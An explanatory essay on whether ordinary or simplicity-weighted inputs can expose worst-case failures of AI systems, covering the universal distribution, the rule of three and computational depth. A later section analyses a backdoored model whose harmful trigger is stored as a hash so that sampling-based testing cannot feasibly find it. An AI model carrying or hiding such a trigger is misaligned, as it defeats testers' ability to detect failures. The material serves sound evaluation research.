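# Can naturally occurring inputs reveal the worst-case failures of AI systems?

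## What are natural inputs, and what would it mean for them to reveal the worst case?

Before releasing an AI system such as a chatbot, a company runs it on a set of test inputs and checks the outputs for errors and harm. Typical test sets contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models (the systems behind chatbots) process billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT alone more than 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, ChatGPT receives 1,000 messages, as many as a test set might contain, in about a thirtieth of a second.

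A model can pass every test and still fail in use, and the failures that matter most may be among the rarest. People or programs can search for inputs that break the system, but this takes a lot of work, and they have to guess where to look. Testing would be easier if ordinary inputs, in large enough numbers, revealed the worst failures without such a search. *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitányi, 1992) gives a mathematical reason to take this idea seriously. It proves that when inputs are drawn from a particular distribution that favours simple ones, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is as bad as its worst, up to a constant factor. It is far from obvious how much of this carries over to an AI system and a tester with limited time and money, and the answer depends a good deal on what "ordinary" means.

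### Inputs, failures and graders

An input is whatever the system receives before it answers, such as a list of numbers for a sorting program or the conversation so far for a chatbot. An *input distribution* specifies how likely each possible input is to come up, in a test or in use. A tester who picks at random from last week's conversations uses a different distribution from one who asks colleagues for trick questions.

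The *failure set* is all the inputs on which the system does what it must not do. The term comes from software testing, where *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines it relative to a written specification of allowed behaviour. The *grader*, which software testers call an oracle, is the person, program or other AI model that decides whether a given output counts as a failure.

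Frankl and colleagues assume a program that always gives the same result on the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on Monday and dangerous instructions on Tuesday. Jones and colleagues therefore work with the *elicitation probability* of a prompt, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. To get a failure set back, a tester has to choose a threshold, say 1 in 1,000, and count every prompt above it. A threshold of zero would be useless for most models, because a model that samples its words typically gives nearly any answer some minuscule chance. If D(x) is the probability of drawing input x and e(x) is its elicitation probability, then the chance that a single test produces a failure is

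p = Σ D(x) · e(x), summed over all inputs x.

When e(x) is always 0 or 1, this is just the total probability of the failure set.

*Average-case* performance is performance averaged over an input distribution, and *worst-case* performance is performance on the single worst input, however improbable. The standard illustration is Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. Its average running time over all orderings of a list of n items is proportional to n log n, but its worst is proportional to n². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps versus a trillion. In the textbook version, the worst input is a list that is already in order. *The Miraculous Universal Distribution* (Kirchherr, Li and Vitányi, 1997) remarks that computers seem to spend much of their time sorting lists that are already nearly sorted, so the average over all orderings is not the average that users get.

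The same vocabulary applies to failures. In their survey *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) observe that every definition of good average performance requires some set of "bad" inputs to have low probability, where "bad" may mean slow or wrong. For an AI system with a pass-or-fail grader, the average case is the failure rate p, while the worst case is a failure if the failure set contains even one input.

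### Two senses of "natural"

In the everyday sense, natural inputs are those that arise in ordinary use, without anyone searching for a failure. Examples include a homework question, a broken spreadsheet formula, and a long complaint about a landlord. The boundary is slightly blurry because some real users do try to break chatbots, and their attempts appear in the same logs as everything else.

Theorists ask for much less. Li and Vitányi's result concerns inputs from any algorithmic process. They require the distribution to be *enumerable*, meaning that a program can approximate each input's probability from below, getting closer the longer it runs. Bogdanov and Trevisan discuss a stricter condition. They write that one can argue that any distribution that occurs "in nature" should be *samplable*, meaning that a program can draw from it in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by some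 fixed power of the input's length). This is presumably because whatever produced the inputs had to finish producing them.

By this standard, almost every source of inputs is natural, including a program that prints only zeros and an attacker's script that tries a million prompts and keeps the ones that work. A theorem about all such sources covers the attacker as well as a student doing homework. This breadth is a large part of the theorem's strength, but it is also why a tester may learn little from it about what people will type next week. Anyone who infers "this holds for our chat logs" from "this holds for natural distributions" has changed the meaning of "natural".

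In practice a tester has four main sources of inputs to choose from:

- Uniform random testing gives every input of a given length the same chance.
- Testing on real use draws from records of what people have sent. OpenAI's researchers did this in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by replaying recent conversations with a new model's answers in place of the old ones.
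- Simplicity-weighted sampling gives more probability to inputs with short descriptions.
- Adversarial testing, or *red-teaming*, is deliberate search by people or models for inputs that make the system fail. Its distribution shifts as the searchers learn what works.

### Description length and the universal distribution

The three words "a million zeros" specify a string of a million digits. If you flip a fair coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, there is almost certainly no way to convey the result that is much shorter than reading it out.

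The *description length* of a string x, written K(x) and also called prefix Kolmogorov complexity, makes the contrast exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that takes no input, prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because an interpreter of fixed length lets one language run programs written in another.

Most strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of every length has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

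The *universal distribution* turns description length into probability:

m(x) = 2^(−K(x)).

Each extra bit of description halves a string's weight, so a string with a 100-bit description gets about 10³⁰ times the weight of one that needs 200 bits.

Probabilities must add up to no more than 1, but with ordinary programs these weights add up to more. For every length n, some string has a description of only about log n bits, which gives it a weight of about 1/n, and the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The mathematician Leonid Levin solved this problem by allowing only *self-delimiting* programs, a set in which no program is the beginning of another. The total then never exceeds 1. Kirchherr and colleagues suggest picturing a language in which every program ends with the word "stop" and the word appears nowhere else.

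Up to a constant factor, m(x) is also the probability that a program prints x and halts if we choose each of its bits by flipping a coin. No general method can tell which programs halt, so we can't compute m(x) exactly for every x. We can't compute K(x) for every x either, so a tester who wants inputs weighted by simplicity has to use a computable substitute.

The number 2ⁿ, which in binary is a 1 followed by n zeros, illustrates the size of these weights. Li and Vitányi calculate that its description length is about log n + 2 log log n bits, with logarithms to base 2, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. Ignoring the constant, a million zeros gives a description length of about 29 bits and a weight of around 1 in 400 million. A string of a million coin flips nearly always needs more than a million bits, so its weight is below 1 in 10^301,000.

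Suppose an image program crashes on only one million-bit input, the one that is all zeros. Uniform random testing has a 2^(−1,000,000) chance per test of finding the crash, so in practice it never will. Simplicity-weighted sampling might find it within billions of tests if the constant is small, which is feasible for a fast program. Real use would reveal it if somebody uploaded a blank image, and somebody probably will. A tester who thinks about edge cases would try that input within minutes. If the bad input were a patternless string instead, the first three methods would be hopeless unless a user happened to send it, and a searcher who could read the program's code would have the best chance of finding it.

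*Dominance* is the tool for comparing distributions in general. Distribution Q dominates distribution P if Q gives every input at least a fixed fraction of the probability that P gives it. As a formula, there is a constant c such that

c · Q(x) ≥ P(x) for every input x.

Summing this over a failure set F gives Q(F) ≥ P(F)/c, so a tester who draws from Q instead of P needs at most about c times as many tests to hit the same failures. A tester who takes half of the tests from real logs and half from anywhere else has c = 2, and so needs at most twice as many tests to find the failures they would have found using logs alone.

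Levin proved that m dominates every enumerable distribution, which is why it is called "universal". Li and Vitányi give the constant c as roughly 2^(K(P)), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. If that program takes 100 bits, c is about 10³⁰. For a tester who can run only 100,000 tests, a guarantee with a constant that large is of very little use on its own.

### What a sample can show

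Suppose each test has probability p of producing a failure, and the tests are independent. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and N tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of catching at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain. By the formula, the chance is about 9.5%. A tester would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing that failure.

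Zero failures in N tests give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error can't provide this bound because, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, it breaks down when the count is zero. It gives a margin of zero, as if ten clean tests proved the system perfect. The bound comes instead from finding the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^N, is 0.05. Solving gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Doctors know this as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

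With N = 100,000, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. A system that passes all 100,000 tests could therefore still fail 75,000 times a day if it handles 2.5 billion messages daily.

Even this bound depends on assumptions. The tests must come from the same distribution as the use the tester cares about, and the grader must detect every failure. A grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound to 6/N. The bound is also weaker when nobody knows in advance what kind of failure to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit was certain to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, about 700,000 sampled responses gave a detection threshold of 0.00286%, whereas the rule of three would have given about 0.0004%.

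This arithmetic also gives the title question a definite meaning. Natural inputs reveal the worst failures if those failures have a total probability of at least about 3/N under the natural distribution, where N is a number of inputs that a tester can feasibly run and grade. Whether they do depends on the system and the distribution, and a tester cannot determine it from the sample size.

A tester may want to know how often a failure happens, or whether it can happen at all. Frankl and colleagues make a similar distinction for ordinary software. In *operational testing*, the tester runs the program on the inputs expected in real use and waits for failures, in order to estimate reliability. In *debug testing*, the tester probes wherever bugs seem likely, in order to remove them. Debug testing may find more bugs, but it may also waste effort on failures that almost never occur in operation,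 and it gives the tester no defensible estimate of how reliable the program is after the fixes.

How often a system fails depends on the input distribution, so ten thousand failures found by a red team do not give a failure rate for ordinary users. The source of the input hardly matters when the question is whether a system can fail at all, because one genuine failure shows that it can. Ruling failure out would require testing every input. Frankl and colleagues could emphasize frequency because they measured a bug's importance only by how much it adds to the failure rate, and they acknowledge that this ignores the bug's consequences. Jones and colleagues are concerned with cases where that simplification is unsafe because a single failure can be catastrophic, such as a model giving out working instructions for a chemical weapon.

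## Why does weighting inputs by simplicity make the worst case common?

Quicksort, the sorting method from the previous section, shows how a few bad inputs can dominate an average. Its simplest version takes the first item in the list as the *pivot* and compares every other item with it, splitting them into a group of smaller items and a group of larger ones. It then repeats this on each group until there is nothing left to split. In a randomly ordered list, the pivot usually falls somewhere in the middle of the range, so the groups shrink quickly. Sorting 1,000 different items in random order takes about 11,000 comparisons on average.

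If the list is already in order, the pivot is the smallest item, so one group is empty and the other contains all 999 remaining items. Each round of comparisons therefore removes only one item. Sorting the whole list takes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons, about 45 times the average for a randomly ordered list.

Now suppose that 10% of the lists a program receives are already sorted and the rest are in random order. The average becomes

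0.9 × 11,000 + 0.1 × 499,500 ≈ 60,000 comparisons,

and the sorted lists account for more than 80% of the work. For lists of a million items, the same mixture averages about 50 billion comparisons, some 2,000 times the random average of 25 million. As long as sorted lists keep their 10% share, the average can't fall below a tenth of the worst case at any length. With a 1% share, it can't fall below a hundredth.

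Similarly, in Li and Vitányi's theorem, the universal distribution gives the worst input of each length a fixed share of the probability for that length, although that share may be far smaller than 10%.

### Why slow inputs have short descriptions

Other orderings are as slow as the sorted list. If the splitting step keeps items in their original order within each group, Quicksort needs all 499,500 comparisons whenever every pivot is either the smallest or the largest item left. That allows two choices in each of 999 rounds, so 2^999 of the roughly 2^8,530 possible orderings of 1,000 items are the slowest. Specifying an arbitrary ordering takes about 8,530 bits, but specifying one of the slowest takes only 999, plus a short program that turns those bits into a list. The sorted list needs far fewer still.

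The same reasoning applies to any algorithm that is fast on average over all inputs. Its slow inputs must be a small fraction of the total, or they would raise the average running time. A program that contains the algorithm can list these slow inputs and pick one by its position, which takes few bits to write down because the list is short.

The slower the slow inputs are compared with the average, the fewer of them there can be. For Quicksort, Li and Vitányi use only the fact that the average running time is of order n log n. It follows that at most about (log n)/n of the inputs can take n² steps, and that describing one of them takes at most about n − log n + 3 log log n bits. For a million-bit input, that saves about 7 bits. This is enough to show that a truly patternless input can't be among the slowest, but it doesn't make slow inputs common.

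The saving is much greater when the gap is exponential. In *Average case, worst case and the universal distribution*, Matos (2009) considers an algorithm that takes n steps on good inputs and 2ⁿ on bad ones. For its average running time over all n-bit inputs to stay proportional to n, only about n of them can be bad. Specifying a bad input takes roughly log n bits for its length and log n for its place in the list of bad inputs. With n = 100, that is about 14 bits instead of 100, ignoring the fixed length of the program. Each bad input has a weight of around 1/n², or 1 in 10,000, so the average under simplicity weighting is at least about 2^100/10,000, or 10^26 steps, compared with about 100 under the uniform distribution.

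Addition is a more familiar example. When you add 1 to 999,999, the carry runs through every digit, but in most sums it stops after a few digits. Li and Vitányi (1997), in *Average-Case Analysis Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann proved half a century earlier that when two random n-bit numbers are added, the longest run of carries is at most about log n places on average. For million-bit numbers that is about 20 places. Adding 1 to a string of a million ones gives a run of a million, yet this input has a very short description, "a million ones, plus one".

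However, a worst input may have a short description without looking simple. Sorted lists are bad for Quicksort, and one obvious defence is to take the pivot from somewhere else in the list, but this only makes a different list the worst case. In *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, McIlroy (1999) describes a program that builds a bad list while Quicksort is running, by deciding how items compare only when Quicksort compares them. He demonstrates it on C's standard sorting function. The resulting list may look jumbled to a person, but anyone who has the sorting function and McIlroy's program can regenerate it from its length alone. Its description length is therefore at most the size of those two programs plus a few bits for the length.

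### The proof

*When Average Case is the Worst Case* (2004), a blog post on the theorem, explains the idea by saying that a small set of worst inputs has a short description. This intuition is right, but the proof doesn't need the set to be small, because it uses only the first worst input of each length.

Let A be any algorithm that halts on every input, and let t(x) be its running time on input x. Write T(n) for the longest running time on any n-bit input, and aₙ for the total weight that m gives to all n-bit inputs. The average running time at length n is then

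average(n) = (1/aₙ) · Σ m(x) · t(x), summed over all n-bit inputs x.

Dividing by aₙ makes the weights at length n add up to 1. The proof has five steps:

1. Run A on every n-bit input. There are 2ⁿ of them and A halts on each, so this search finishes, although it may take absurdly long. Let wₙ be the first input, in dictionary order, on which A takes the full T(n) steps.
2. Define a new distribution P that puts all the weight of length n on this one input: P(wₙ) = aₙ, and P(x) = 0 for every other n-bit x. The total weight of P is the same as that of m, so it is at most 1.
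3. Check that a program can approximate P from below. Given x, the program measures its length n and finds wₙ as in step 1. If x isn't wₙ, the answer is 0. If it is, the program runs all possible programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and watches for those that print an n-bit string. Whenever it finds a new string or a shorter program for an old one, its estimate of aₙ rises. The estimates never overshoot, and they approach the true value.
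4. Apply dominance. Because P is enumerable, there is a constant c such that c · m(x) ≥ P(x) for every x. For x = wₙ this gives c · m(wₙ) ≥ aₙ, so the worst input has at least a fraction 1/c of the probability at its length.
5. Drop every term of the average except the one for wₙ. What remains is at least (1/c) · T(n).

The average can't exceed the worst case either, so

T(n)/c ≤ average(n) ≤ T(n) for every length n.

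The constant c is again about 2^(K(P)) and does not depend on n. The program for P has to contain A, or something equivalent, along with the search in step 1 and the procedure for approximating m. Li and Vitányi point out that the average gets closer to the worst case as the inputs that produce the worst case become easier to describe.

The worst input's share of the probability doesn't shrink as inputs get longer, even though a larger n takes more bits to write down, because every program that prints an n-bit string already determines n. Kobayashi (1993), in *On Malign Input Distributions for Algorithms*, gives a version of the proof that uses this fact. A fixed piece of code, h bits long, can be put in front of any such program to run it, measure the length of its output, and print wₙ, the worst input of that length, instead. Every program for an n-bit string therefore has a companion,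 h bits longer, that prints wₙ. When coin flips choose the bits of a program, the companion is 2^(−h) times as likely as the original. Summing over all the originals shows that wₙ has at least about 2^(−h) of the total probability of n-bit strings.

The theorem assumes very little about the running time except that a program can compute it, and Li and Vitányi note that the same proof works for memory use. They also apply the theorem to *NP-complete* problems, a large family that includes many scheduling and routing problems. Solutions to these problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding them. If instances are drawn from m, every algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time on average, unless P = NP, which would mean that all these problems have fast methods.

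These results describe growth, and their guarantees can be too weak to matter at practical sizes. Suppose the program for P fits into 100 bits, which is very optimistic, so that c is about 10^30. For a list of 1,000 items, the theorem then guarantees an average of at least 499,500/10^30 comparisons, which is less than one. The guarantee doesn't exceed the average for ordinary random lists until the lists have more than 10^32 items. The true average under m may be much higher than the guaranteed one, because c is only a bound, but the theorem doesn't show how much higher.

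### From slow answers to wrong ones

For an AI system, wrong or harmful answers usually matter more than slow ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan give a version of the theorem for wrong answers, which they call the theorem of "Levin, Li and Vitányi". The proof they give follows Li and Vitányi. In a footnote, they credit Levin with the first proof but cite no publication for it.

Their Theorem 16 concerns yes-or-no questions that are *decidable*, meaning some program always answers them correctly given enough time. Suppose a fast algorithm A sometimes answers such a question incorrectly, and its n-bit inputs are drawn from m, rescaled so that the weights at length n add up to 1. If the probability of a wrong answer is at most 1/n³ at every length n, then A is wrong on only finitely many inputs. Adding a table of corrections for those inputs makes A always right and keeps it just as fast, up to a constant.

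The proof compares two estimates of the description length of an error. Suppose A makes at least one error at length n, and let x be the first in dictionary order. A short program can find it: go through the n-bit inputs in order, run A on each, work out the right answer by the slow but reliable method, and stop at the first mismatch. The only part of this program that varies is the number n, which takes log n + 2 log log n bits to write in self-delimiting form. So

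K(x) ≤ log n + 2 log log n + C,

where C covers the rest of the program, including A and the reliable method.

The assumed error rate gives a bound in the other direction. The probability of x can't exceed that of all the errors together, so m(x)/aₙ ≤ 1/n³. Since aₙ is at most 1, m(x) is also at most 1/n³, and therefore

K(x) ≥ 3 log n.

Bogdanov and Trevisan use a longer argument here. They estimate how small aₙ can be and get about 2 log n − 2 log log n, which is weaker but still sufficient.

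For million-bit inputs, describing the first error takes at least 60 bits by the second bound and at most 29 + C bits by the first. If C is less than 31, these bounds contradict each other, so there can't be an error at that length. Whatever C is, 3 log n eventually exceeds the upper bound, and beyond that length A makes no errors. The bounds conflict because a rare error would have to be hard to describe, yet the first one can always be described briefly as "the first error at length n".

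The five-step proof gives a stronger result when we apply it to errors. What follows is a derivation from the 1992 theorem, which Li and Vitányi state only for computing resources. Kobayashi's more general theorem also covers it, because that theorem applies to any program that picks out one input for each length. Let P put all the weight of length n on the first error at that length, if there is one, and no weight on anything else. A program can approximate this P from below exactly as before, so dominance again gives a constant c, and

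failure rate at length n ≥ 1/c, whenever there is any failure at length n.

Under this distribution, the failure rate at a given length is either zero or at least 1/c. A tester who could draw from m and had enough time could therefore rule out failure by sampling. If any n-bit failure exists, about 3c independent draws at that length will reveal at least one with 95% probability. This is the rule of three from the previous section, but clean tests are now evidence that no failure exists at that length, whereas before they only limited the failure rate.

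The first error in dictionary order may be trivial. But if a program can score how much harm each answer does, the original proof works with that score in place of running time. For each input length, the most harmful input then has a fixed share of the probability, so the average harm is within a constant factor of the maximum.

A tester who fixes failures one by one also wants to know about the second error and the thousandth. P can give the k-th error at each length a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of that length's weight, since these shares add up to no more than 1. Dominance then guarantees the thousandth error at least about a millionth of the probability it would guarantee an error that had the whole weight, so the probability of sampling later errors doesn't vanish either.

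### What the result assumes

The algorithm must be fixed because the constant c depends on it. A company that retrains its model gets a new algorithm with a new constant. The algorithm must also halt on every input, because otherwise the search for the first failure could run forever on one input.

The theorem requires correctness to be decidable, which means the grader must be a program that always finishes and always gives the right verdict. This is reasonable for sorting, where a program can check whether the output is in order. It is much less reasonable for judging whether an answer helps someone build a weapon, where even experts may disagree. If the grader is a program that makes mistakes, the theorem applies to the inputs it marks as failures, which may not be the ones the tester cares about.

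The algorithm must always give the same answer to the same input. A language model that samples its words meets this requirement only if the tester fixes the random numbers in advance or counts a prompt as a failure when its elicitation probability exceeds a threshold that a program can check.

These results also hold only up to a constant, so "finitely many errors" can be a lot of errors. With c = 10^30 again, an error rate of 1/n³ falls below 1/c only when n passes 10 billion bits, which is more than a gigabyte. The guarantee allows errors at every length up to that point, and almost nobody will ever type a longer prompt. The guaranteed constant is far larger for a neural network, because the program for P has to include the network's weights unless a shorter description exists.

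### Do real inputs follow this distribution?

Because of their theorem, Li and Vitányi think the worst case matters considerably in practice. They argue that real inputs often come from computable or enumerable distributions and therefore lie close to m, so averages over the uniform distribution may mislead.

Sorting gives them some support. McIlroy, Bostic and McIlroy report that production versions of Quicksort have taken quadratic time in practice. If the lists that people sort were in random order, this would almost never happen with long lists.

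The formal argument rests on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. Let P now be the distribution that real inputs come from, and consider the ratio m(x)/P(x) for an input x drawn from P. Its average is

Σ P(x) · m(x)/P(x) ≤ Σ m(x) ≤ 1.

A ratio whose average is at most 1 can exceed k with probability at most 1/k. Dominance limits it from below, so with probability at least 1 − 1/k,

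P(x)/c ≤ m(x) ≤ k · P(x).

For instance, if the shortest program for P is 100 bits long, then for at least 99% of the inputs that P produces, m(x) is between about 10^(−30) times P(x) and 100 times P(x).

*No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) discusses the same inequality in connection with prediction, where the task is to work out from past data which process is producing it. The paper explains why an approximation that is off by a factor of 10^30, or about 2^100, can be close enough for this purpose. Rival explanations of a long string typically give it probabilities that differ by factors exponential in its length. If they differ by a factor of 2^1,000,000, an error of 2^100 is negligible.

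But a tester can't use the inequality to work out how often the system fails. The uniform distribution is simple and computable, so the argument applies to it too, and a typical random list has a probability under m that is close, in this sense, to its uniform probability. Yet Quicksort takes n log n steps on average under the uniform distribution and n² under m. So two distributions can be close in this sense and still give very different averages. The inequality covers the inputs that P usually produces, but the slow lists can all be among the inputs that P rarely produces, and m may give those far more weight than P does.

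Dominance holds in only one direction. Sampling from m would eventually reveal any failure that real use reveals, but a failure that is common under m may never occur in real use.

Kobayashi, however, found it difficult to imagine a real situation that produces inputs according to m. He also worried that the theorem might be an interesting but pathological phenomenon if m were the only distribution with the property. He then constructed others, for example by choosing each bit of a program with a coin flip that has some chance of producing nothing. These show that the theorem isn't peculiar to m, but they don't make it much more applicable in practice. Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, had already shown that no distribution computable in polynomial time has the property for all algorithms that take more than linear time.

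Goldreich, in *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity*, likewise expects real-life problems to come from samplable distributions, a much narrower class than the enumerable ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan draw a lesson nearly opposite to Li and Vitányi's. They reason that if we allow every distribution, studying the average case becomes the same as studying the worst case, so it is natural to consider only distributions that a fast program can compute or sample. Their reading seems better for someone testing an AI system, because the theorem gives good reason to expect worst inputs with short descriptions but no reason to expect users to send them.

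Quicksort's two kinds of bad list illustrate the difference. Both the sorted list and the one that McIlroy's program builds have short descriptions, so both get a large weight under m. Sorted lists are common in practice, but the other kind will probably turn up only if somebody runs McIlroy's program.

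## What is left of that result for a real AI system and a sampler that must finish?

Li and Vitányi's theorem guarantees the worst input of each length a share of at least 1/c, where c is about 2 to the power of the length of a program that picks that input out. For a sorting routine, such a program might be a few hundred bits long. For a language model, it has to include the model. A trillion weights of 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, so the guaranteed share is about

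2^(−8,000,000,000,000),

or 1 in 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion.

For prompts up to a terabyte long, a simpler argument gives a tester a stronger guarantee than the theorem does. Any n-bit string has a description of about n + 2 log n bits, because a program can contain the string and print it. A prompt of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read) is roughly 4 megabytes of text, or 32 million bits, so every prompt of that length has a weight of at least about 2^(−32,000,000).

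Considering longer inputs doesn't make the theorem useful here either, because a real model has a maximum prompt length and therefore a finite number of possible inputs. Antunes (2002), in *Useful Information*, describes the average and worst running times as being "of the same order of magnitude". This means within a constant factor, which can be any size, rather than within a factor of ten. Suppose a program stops at once on every input except one, on which it runs for a quadrillion steps. The theorem holds with a large enough constant, even though the program is terrible on that input. Some constant always works for a system with finitely many inputs, so only the constant's size matters.

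Shortening the model's description would raise the guaranteed share, but not enough, because even a thousandfold compression would leave 8 billion bits. In some cases the true share is also tiny. If a model's only failure is on a patternless prompt of 10,000 bits, that prompt has a weight of about 2^(−10,000), which no proof can increase.

### Giving the sampler the model

A tester usually has the model, so the bits needed to describe the model don't have to be counted. The *conditional* description length K(x | M) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the model M as input. Weighting each x by 2^(−K(x | M)) gives a universal distribution conditional on the model. The proof of the theorem works as before, but the program that picks out the failure is now much shorter. If the program is also given the grader, it only needs to contain the loop from the proof, which tries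 the n-bit inputs in order and stops at the first failure.

If this loop takes 100 bits in some compact language, the first failure at each length has a share of about 1 in 10^30. That is vastly larger than 1 in 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion, but 10^30 draws are still far too many for anyone to make.

To draw from the universal distribution, you flip coins to write a program and then run it. With a small but fixed probability, the program you write is the loop, which tries prompts on the model until it finds one that makes the model fail. The worst-case failures therefore come from an adversary within the distribution that searches for them exhaustively.

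A tester who wanted that search could run it directly and save a factor of 10^30. The search would still be hopeless for most prompts, because there are about 2 × 10^28 strings of just 20 lower-case letters and it might have to run the model on every one.

### The choice of programming language

Switching from one programming language to another can change a string's description length by up to a fixed number of bits. This doesn't matter when strings can be arbitrarily long, but it can completely change the result of a finite test.

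Any self-delimiting language can be turned into a new one that heavily favors any chosen prompt, say "hello". In the new language, if a program starts with ten zeros, the computer ignores them and runs the rest in the old language. If there is a 1 anywhere in the first ten bits, the computer stops there and prints "hello". The new language can do everything the old one could, but each program needs ten extra bits. If coin flips choose the bits, the chance of at least one 1 among the first ten is 1,023/1,024, so "hello" gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

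The failure rate under this distribution is at least 99.9% if "hello" makes the model fail and below 0.1% if it doesn't, whatever the other prompts do. With 20 zeros instead of 10, these figures become 99.9999% and 0.0001%. So if a model has at least one input that makes it fail and one that doesn't, its failure rate can be as close to 0% or 100% as you like, depending on the language.

No sensible tester would choose this language, but reasonable languages also differ in which inputs they make simple. In an ordinary programming language, a million zeros has a very short description, while an everyday English sentence has to be spelled out almost letter by letter. A code built from a language model's predictions would give the sentence a much shorter description. A failure rate under simplicity-weighted sampling is therefore meaningful only relative to the language that defines simplicity,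 and a tester has to choose that language by thinking about which inputs matter.

### A trigger that is simple but slow to find

So far the sampler has had unlimited time. To see what changes when it must finish, consider two models that do something harmful if the prompt contains a certain random 128-bit string s (32 hexadecimal characters) and behave well otherwise.

The first model stores s in plain form in 16 consecutive weights and compares the prompt with it. The second stores only a *hash* of s. A cryptographic hash function turns any string into a fixed-length value, here 256 bits. It is quick to compute, but cryptographers believe it is *one-way*, meaning that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the value to the string. The second model hashes each candidate string in the prompt and compares the result with the stored value, so it recognizes s without containing it.

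Given the model, both triggers have short descriptions. The first can be described as "copy the 16 weights that start at position p", and with a trillion weights, writing down p takes about 40 bits. The second can be described as "try every 128-bit string and print the first one whose hash is stored at position p", which also takes about 40 bits, apart from the fixed code around it. The conditional universal distribution therefore gives the two triggers similar probabilities.

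The descriptions differ in how long they take to run. Copying 16 weights might take 1,000 steps, while searching for a string with the right hash takes about 2^127 attempts on average. At 10^21 attempts per second, that many attempts would take more than 5 billion years.

Levin proposed a measure that counts both length and time. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as

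Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log t, over all programs p that print x within t steps,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. In the conditional version, Kt(x | M), the program can read the model.

For the trigger in plain form, Kt is about 40 + log 1,000, or 50 bits. For the hashed trigger, the search would cost about 40 + 127 + 10 = 177 bits, so it is cheaper to ignore the model and write out s in full, which costs about 128 + 10 = 138 bits. Leaving out the fixed code, the comparison looks like this:

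| | Trigger in plain form | Hashed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description, given the model | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Steps needed to run that description | about 1,000 | about 10^41 |
| Kt, given the model | 50 bits | 138 bits |

Kt matters to a tester because it measures how long a search takes. Levin's search method runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of length |p| that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^|p| · t steps in total, which is 2^Kt. Lu and Oliveira illustrate this with prime numbers. If some n-bit primes have a Kt of λ, a computer can find one in roughly 2^λ steps.

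For the trigger in plain form, 2^50 is about 10^15 steps, which is feasible. The tester also has to run the model to check the candidates, and there are a trillion starting positions. At 2.5 billion runs a day, the rate at which people send messages to ChatGPT, this would take 400 days. For the hashed trigger, 2^138 is about 3 × 10^41 steps, and having the model saves no steps compared with guessing s blindly.

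In a real network, training would probably spread a trigger over many weights, and the program that reads it out would be longer and slower. But the contrast doesn't depend on where the bits are. Antunes makes the same point about the theorem itself. Worst inputs always have a pattern, but it is "the very pattern of being a worst case ...", and computing the input from that description can take exponential time.

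### What a sampler that has to finish can reach

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, give a name to what separates the two triggers. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit t, which depends on the length of x. The *computational depth* of x is

depth(x) = K^t(x) − K(x),

the number of extra bits you need if you can't wait for the shortest program to finish.

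A million zeros has almost no depth, because its short program is also fast. A million coin flips has almost none either, because no program much shorter than the string will print it at any speed. Deep strings have short descriptions that take a long time to unpack. An example is "the first 1,000-bit string that no program shorter than 999 bits prints within 2^1,000 steps". Such a string must exist, because there are 2^1,000 strings of that length and fewer than 2^999 programs shorter than 999 bits. Its description fits on one line, but any program that prints it within 2^1,000 steps is at least 999 bits long. Given the model, the plain trigger has a depth of roughly zero, while the hashed trigger has a depth of about 128 − 40 = 88 bits.

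The *time-bounded universal distribution* gives each string a weight of 2^(−K^t(x)), so it favours strings with short and fast descriptions. A short calculation from the *Computational Depth* paper shows how it treats deep ones. Multiply each weight by 2^depth and add up:

Σ 2^(−K^t(x)) · 2^(K^t(x) − K(x)) = Σ 2^(−K(x)) ≤ 1.

The average of 2^depth is therefore at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the total weight of all strings with a depth of at least d is at most 2^(−d). Strings deeper than 20 bits together have less than a millionth of the weight. The same calculation works when programs can read the model, and it puts the weight of the hashed trigger below 1 in 10^26.

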